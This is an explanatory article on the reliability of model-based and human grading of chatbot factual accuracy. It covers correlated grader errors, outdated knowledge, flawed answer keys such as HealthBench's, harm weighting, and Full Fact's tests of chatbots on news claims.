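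Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over the questions, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the probability expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracy. If there are four options and both models give the right one an average probability of 0.7, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3, or 0.52. An observed agreement of 0.64 then gives a similarity of 0.12 / 0.48, or 0.25.

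Graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Much of this is legitimate, because accurate models resemble a good grader and also deserve high scores. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the grader. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for Qwen2.5 7B).

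The grader gave both models far more credit than one would expect from their multiple-choice scores. *SLMJury* (2026) found similar leniency in the three best small graders it tested, where 60% to 65% of the mistakes were wrong answers marked as correct. A test for absorbed errors that relied on such graders would miss those answers.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, even when the models came from different developers. Similarity increased only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason.

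### Why a panel of graders adds little

If a single grader is unreliable, a tester might take a vote among several from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tried this with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority verdict of 100 people as the correct answer.

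The number of independent votes in a panel of $k$ graders is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two graders' errors. The correlation was 0.391, so nine graders were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent ones. The majority vote was right for 72.0% of the 1,000 items, and the best single grader for 71.8%. With independent errors, the panel would have reached about 94%.

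Agreement among the models was also weaker evidence than it seemed. All nine models gave the same answer for 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Some of the 29 may be defensible readings, since Kohli deliberately included items on which people had disagreed. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar problem when graders compared pairs of answers: ten graders provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

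Even a second grader of a different kind may not catch the first one's errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a model made specifically for grading decisions, and the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. The results don't show whether the graders shared a blind spot or whether the human labels followed conventions that nobody had told the graders about.

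A second grader may therefore add no protection against an error that several companies' models share, such as "vegetative electron microscopy". Giving the grader a reliable source is a better remedy. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a grader checked short answers for errors. It wrongly flagged 54% of the correct answers when it saw only the question and the answer, but 15% when it also had a reference text. It flagged only 20% when it saw the answer without the question, probably because the question had prompted it to form its own answer and grade against that.

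### Answers that stop being true

A grader's knowledge can also be out of date. Doctors estimate kidney function with a formula based on a blood test. The standard formulas in the United States gave a higher result for Black patients until a 2021 revision removed the adjustment. If a model is trained on decades of medical text, its training data will include the old version many times.

Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, asked four commercial models about race-based ideas of this kind and found that the models repeated debunked claims. Those models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. It does show why a model grader can't settle such questions from memory, because the old formula was once the right answer and the training text may still favour it. People have the same difficulty, and some of the questions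 came from earlier research on misconceptions among medical trainees.

Newer models still give outdated answers, even about widely reported changes. From mid-July 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. According to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots said asylum seekers received £8.86 a week, although the rate had risen to £9.95 in June 2025.

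The right answer can depend on the country too. Hisada and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 answer a Japanese user with chest pain. It told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. The answer scored 0.51 under the translated criteria, which expected Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 under the Japanese version. Of 54 answers from 18 models, none met the translated criterion about the emergency call and 48 met the Japanese one.

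This problem was not visible in the averages, which ranked the models in much the same order under the Japanese and translated criteria. But when the researchers graded identical answers under both, the verdict changed for 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% when they regraded answers under unchanged criteria.

### Mistakes in people's answer keys

Like models, experts are often wrong when they first judge whether a claim is true. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check claims from long research reports written by AI. Working unaided, the specialists correctly judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with known answers.

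The researchers then changed the procedure so that a checking program had to submit evidence whenever it disagreed with the current label, and an expert decided whether to change the label. After four rounds, the experts' accuracy had risen to 90.9%. Part of the gain came from giving them evidence and several chances to correct a mistake. Still, the result suggests that reviewing disputed labels is a better use of experts' time than labelling every claim from scratch.

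Published answer keys contain mistakes too. In 2024, a project called MMLU-Redux rechecked questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU and found errors in the key. HealthBench has similar problems. More than a third of the faults that Hisada and colleagues' reviewers corrected came from the original English criteria, not from the translation or differences between countries. One criterion deducted eight points for desirable first-aid advice. In another case, one criterion gave an answer seven points for stopping a medication, while a second criterion for the same conversation deducted ten points for it.

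*Position* (2026), a paper about medical AI and treatment outcomes, checked the criteria in HealthBench Professional, a later collection based on clinicians' chats, against medical guidelines. It set aside 150 of the 1,135 criteria because they weren't about medicine. The guidelines supported 881 of the remaining 985, contradicted 28 and didn't mention 67. For the other nine, the guidelines described the evidence as lacking or disputed. A language model did most of the checking, and the paper assumes an error rate of up to 3%. The contradicted criteria make up 2.8% of the 985, so the checker's mistakes could account for many of them.

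People can also be persuaded of wrong answers. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges chose between two answers to a question about a text they couldn't read, relying on what language models told them. They chose wrongly 22% of the time when a single model argued for one answer, which could be right or wrong, and 12% of the time when two models argued against each other. The model defending a wrong answer often quoted real passages that seemed to support it and left out the ones that didn't, an omission the judges couldn't notice without seeing the whole text.

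A tester who reads a chatbot's answer without checking its sources may miss factual errors. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* describes a study of more than 3,100 news questions by the company Forum AI. The study found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried factual errors.

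### Grading against a key

Once somebody has written a key listing what a right answer contains, the grader only has to compare answers with it. The evidence favours models much more for this task.

An early example was SAFE (2024), a program that looks up each claim in a long answer with Google and often did better than crowd workers. Crowd workers are not specialists, so this result doesn't show that a program can replace a physician. SAFE's verdicts also depend somewhat on where it searches. When *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a search of Wikipedia, the number of supported claims found per answer had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's number. For unsupported claims, which matter most in a search for errors, the correlation was 0.82.

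HealthBench allows a more demanding comparison between physicians and a model grader. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed its data, in which 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion. The model grader, GPT-4.1, reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met") of 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on a sample and got 0.707.

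Averaging F1 over both verdicts (macro-F1) matters because physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them that often. Its F1 would be 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", giving a macro-F1 of only 0.435. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other, with both rates between 55% and 75%.

That is a low standard, since physicians gave conflicting verdicts in 22.5% of cases. Differences in individual strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians reduced the disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. The odds of a conflict were about 2.5 times higher when a conversation was ambiguous or lacked necessary information, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Testers could therefore reduce some of the disagreement by writing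 clearer cases, although ambiguity and missing information explained only about 3% of it.

Hisada and colleagues made the best recent comparison. Two physicians graded the same answers independently, and a group that included other physicians settled their disagreements. The researchers then compared nine grader set-ups with the final verdicts. The table shows five of the set-ups.

| Grader | Balanced F1 |
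|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 0.851 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.850 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default setting | 0.847 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with a little reasoning | 0.820 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.795 |
| One physician compared with the other | 0.756 |

All nine set-ups scored higher than the physicians, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The models were scored on how often they agreed with the settled verdicts. The physicians' score, 75.6%, is how often two of them gave the same verdict, and both might have been wrong. If their errors were independent and equally frequent, each physician would be right about 86% of the time, because 0.86² + 0.14² is about 0.76. By that estimate, the best models grade about as well as one physician. If physicians tend to make the same errors, those models are somewhat better.

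The best grader in the table is a fairly small open model, so grading doesn't require the most capable system available. But the criteria must be good, and here physicians had the final say over every one. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, also has models grade with criteria that physicians have approved.

### Weighing harm

An error about a film's country of origin matters less than an error about a drug dose. In Alber and colleagues' study, blinded clinicians judged whether each passage could cause harm as well as whether it was false. HealthBench uses points to represent the same judgement about harm.

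Hisada and colleagues instructed GPT-5.5 to leave those points unchanged, so their experiment provides little evidence about whether a model could set them. The physicians changed the points for 14 criteria, and a model might have proposed some of the same changes.

Full Fact and the University of Westminster applied a more explicit method to 112 AI-generated or AI-altered fakes that circulated online between January 2025 and March 2026. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* describes the three questions they asked, in order. Does the fake create a substantially false understanding? Do enough people believe it for a specific consequence to follow? Are those people able and motivated to act on it? They found that 94 of the fakes were substantially misleading, but only 46 met all the conditions for specific harm.

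A program that ranked the fakes by number of views would have done badly at identifying the harmful ones. More than half of those with over a million views had little potential for harm. A fake video of an MP defecting to the Reform UK party had a much smaller audience, yet it came up in Prime Minister's Questions.

A model grader could probably help with the first question, which only requires comparing the fake with the facts. The other two require predicting what people will believe and do. The human ratings are also forecasts, since the study assessed potential harm, not actual harm. If a model had agreed with the researchers, that would have shown that it could copy their judgement, but not that the judgement was right.

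### Full Fact's test of chatbots

From February 2026, Full Fact also tested chatbots on claims its reporters were already checking, and it published the results in August. Just before an article appeared, the reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask about the claim and put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. Staff judged the answers and asked the question again after the article appeared.

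In the first five months, they recorded 39 major errors. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. Grok also described a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia as showing a fire in Tel Aviv.

The figure of 39 counts entries in a list, 33 from before publication and six from after, and some entries cover four models at once. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the figure doesn't give an error rate. The claims were also unusually hard, because professional fact checkers had chosen them and no article debunking them had appeared yet.

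The test also provides little evidence about absorbed errors. Most of the mistakes were about new images and videos, which the models can't have learned about in training. After publication, some models corrected themselves and cited Full Fact's own articles, which shows that they were searching the web. The corrections weren't always complete. Grok withdrew a made-up quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

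OpenAI objected that Full Fact used the developers' interface rather than the ordinary app, and that its prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and reported that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company tried them. Google's retest was easier than the original because the fact checks were online by then. OpenAI's objection about links is more serious, because a model that can't open a link has to guess what the picture shows.

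The table shows who did each part of the work and what a program could take over, judging by the experiments above.

| Task | Who did it | What a program could do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the claims | Reporters, from stories they were already checking | Suggest claims that are spreading quickly |
| Establishing the truth | Reporters | Look for earlier copies of an image and check it for watermarks |
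| Wording the question | Reporters | Draft several neutral versions |
| Asking again after publication | Staff | All of it |
| Grading the answers | Staff | Compare each answer with the finished article and pass doubtful cases to a person |
| Deciding which errors were major | Staff | Suggest an order for people to review |

Before publication, the reporter's draft is the only reliable answer key, which limits how much of the grading a program could do without help. A model grader without the draft could accept the same fake picture the chatbot did. With the draft, it would only have to compare the chatbot's answer with what the reporter wrote.

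The main reason to automate the grading is cost. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes the later test of 22 questions, in which staff annotated the repeated answers by hand on five criteria, such as accuracy and consistency. If five chatbots each answered 22 questions a day for ten weeks, they would produce 7,700 answers, and staff would have to give five verdicts on each, or 38,500 in total. Tobitt (2026), in *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss*, reports that the project has a £400,000 grant for its first year. Full Fact cut about a quarter of its posts at the end of 2025, after losing its funding from Google.

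Forum AI used its own model, built with advice from experts, to grade the answers to its much larger set of questions. The model found a factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections. Unless the model's judgments are compared with people's, a reader can't tell how many of those answers it marked wrong by mistake.

Full Fact's later test would suit a model grader, because staff had already written a benchmark answer to each question. People could then concentrate on answers that the grader marked as doubtful, plus a random sample of the rest. They might also have more time to explain mistakes. When Gemini gave the number of people who had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026 as 12,210, a comparison with the official figure would have shown only that it was wrong. The fact checkers worked out that Gemini had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the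 2,316 arrivals in July, but had not subtracted the arrivals on 1 August.

Somebody would also have to keep the benchmark answers current. The prime minister changed between June and September 2026, so a chatbot that gave the right name in September would have been graded wrong against a key written in June.
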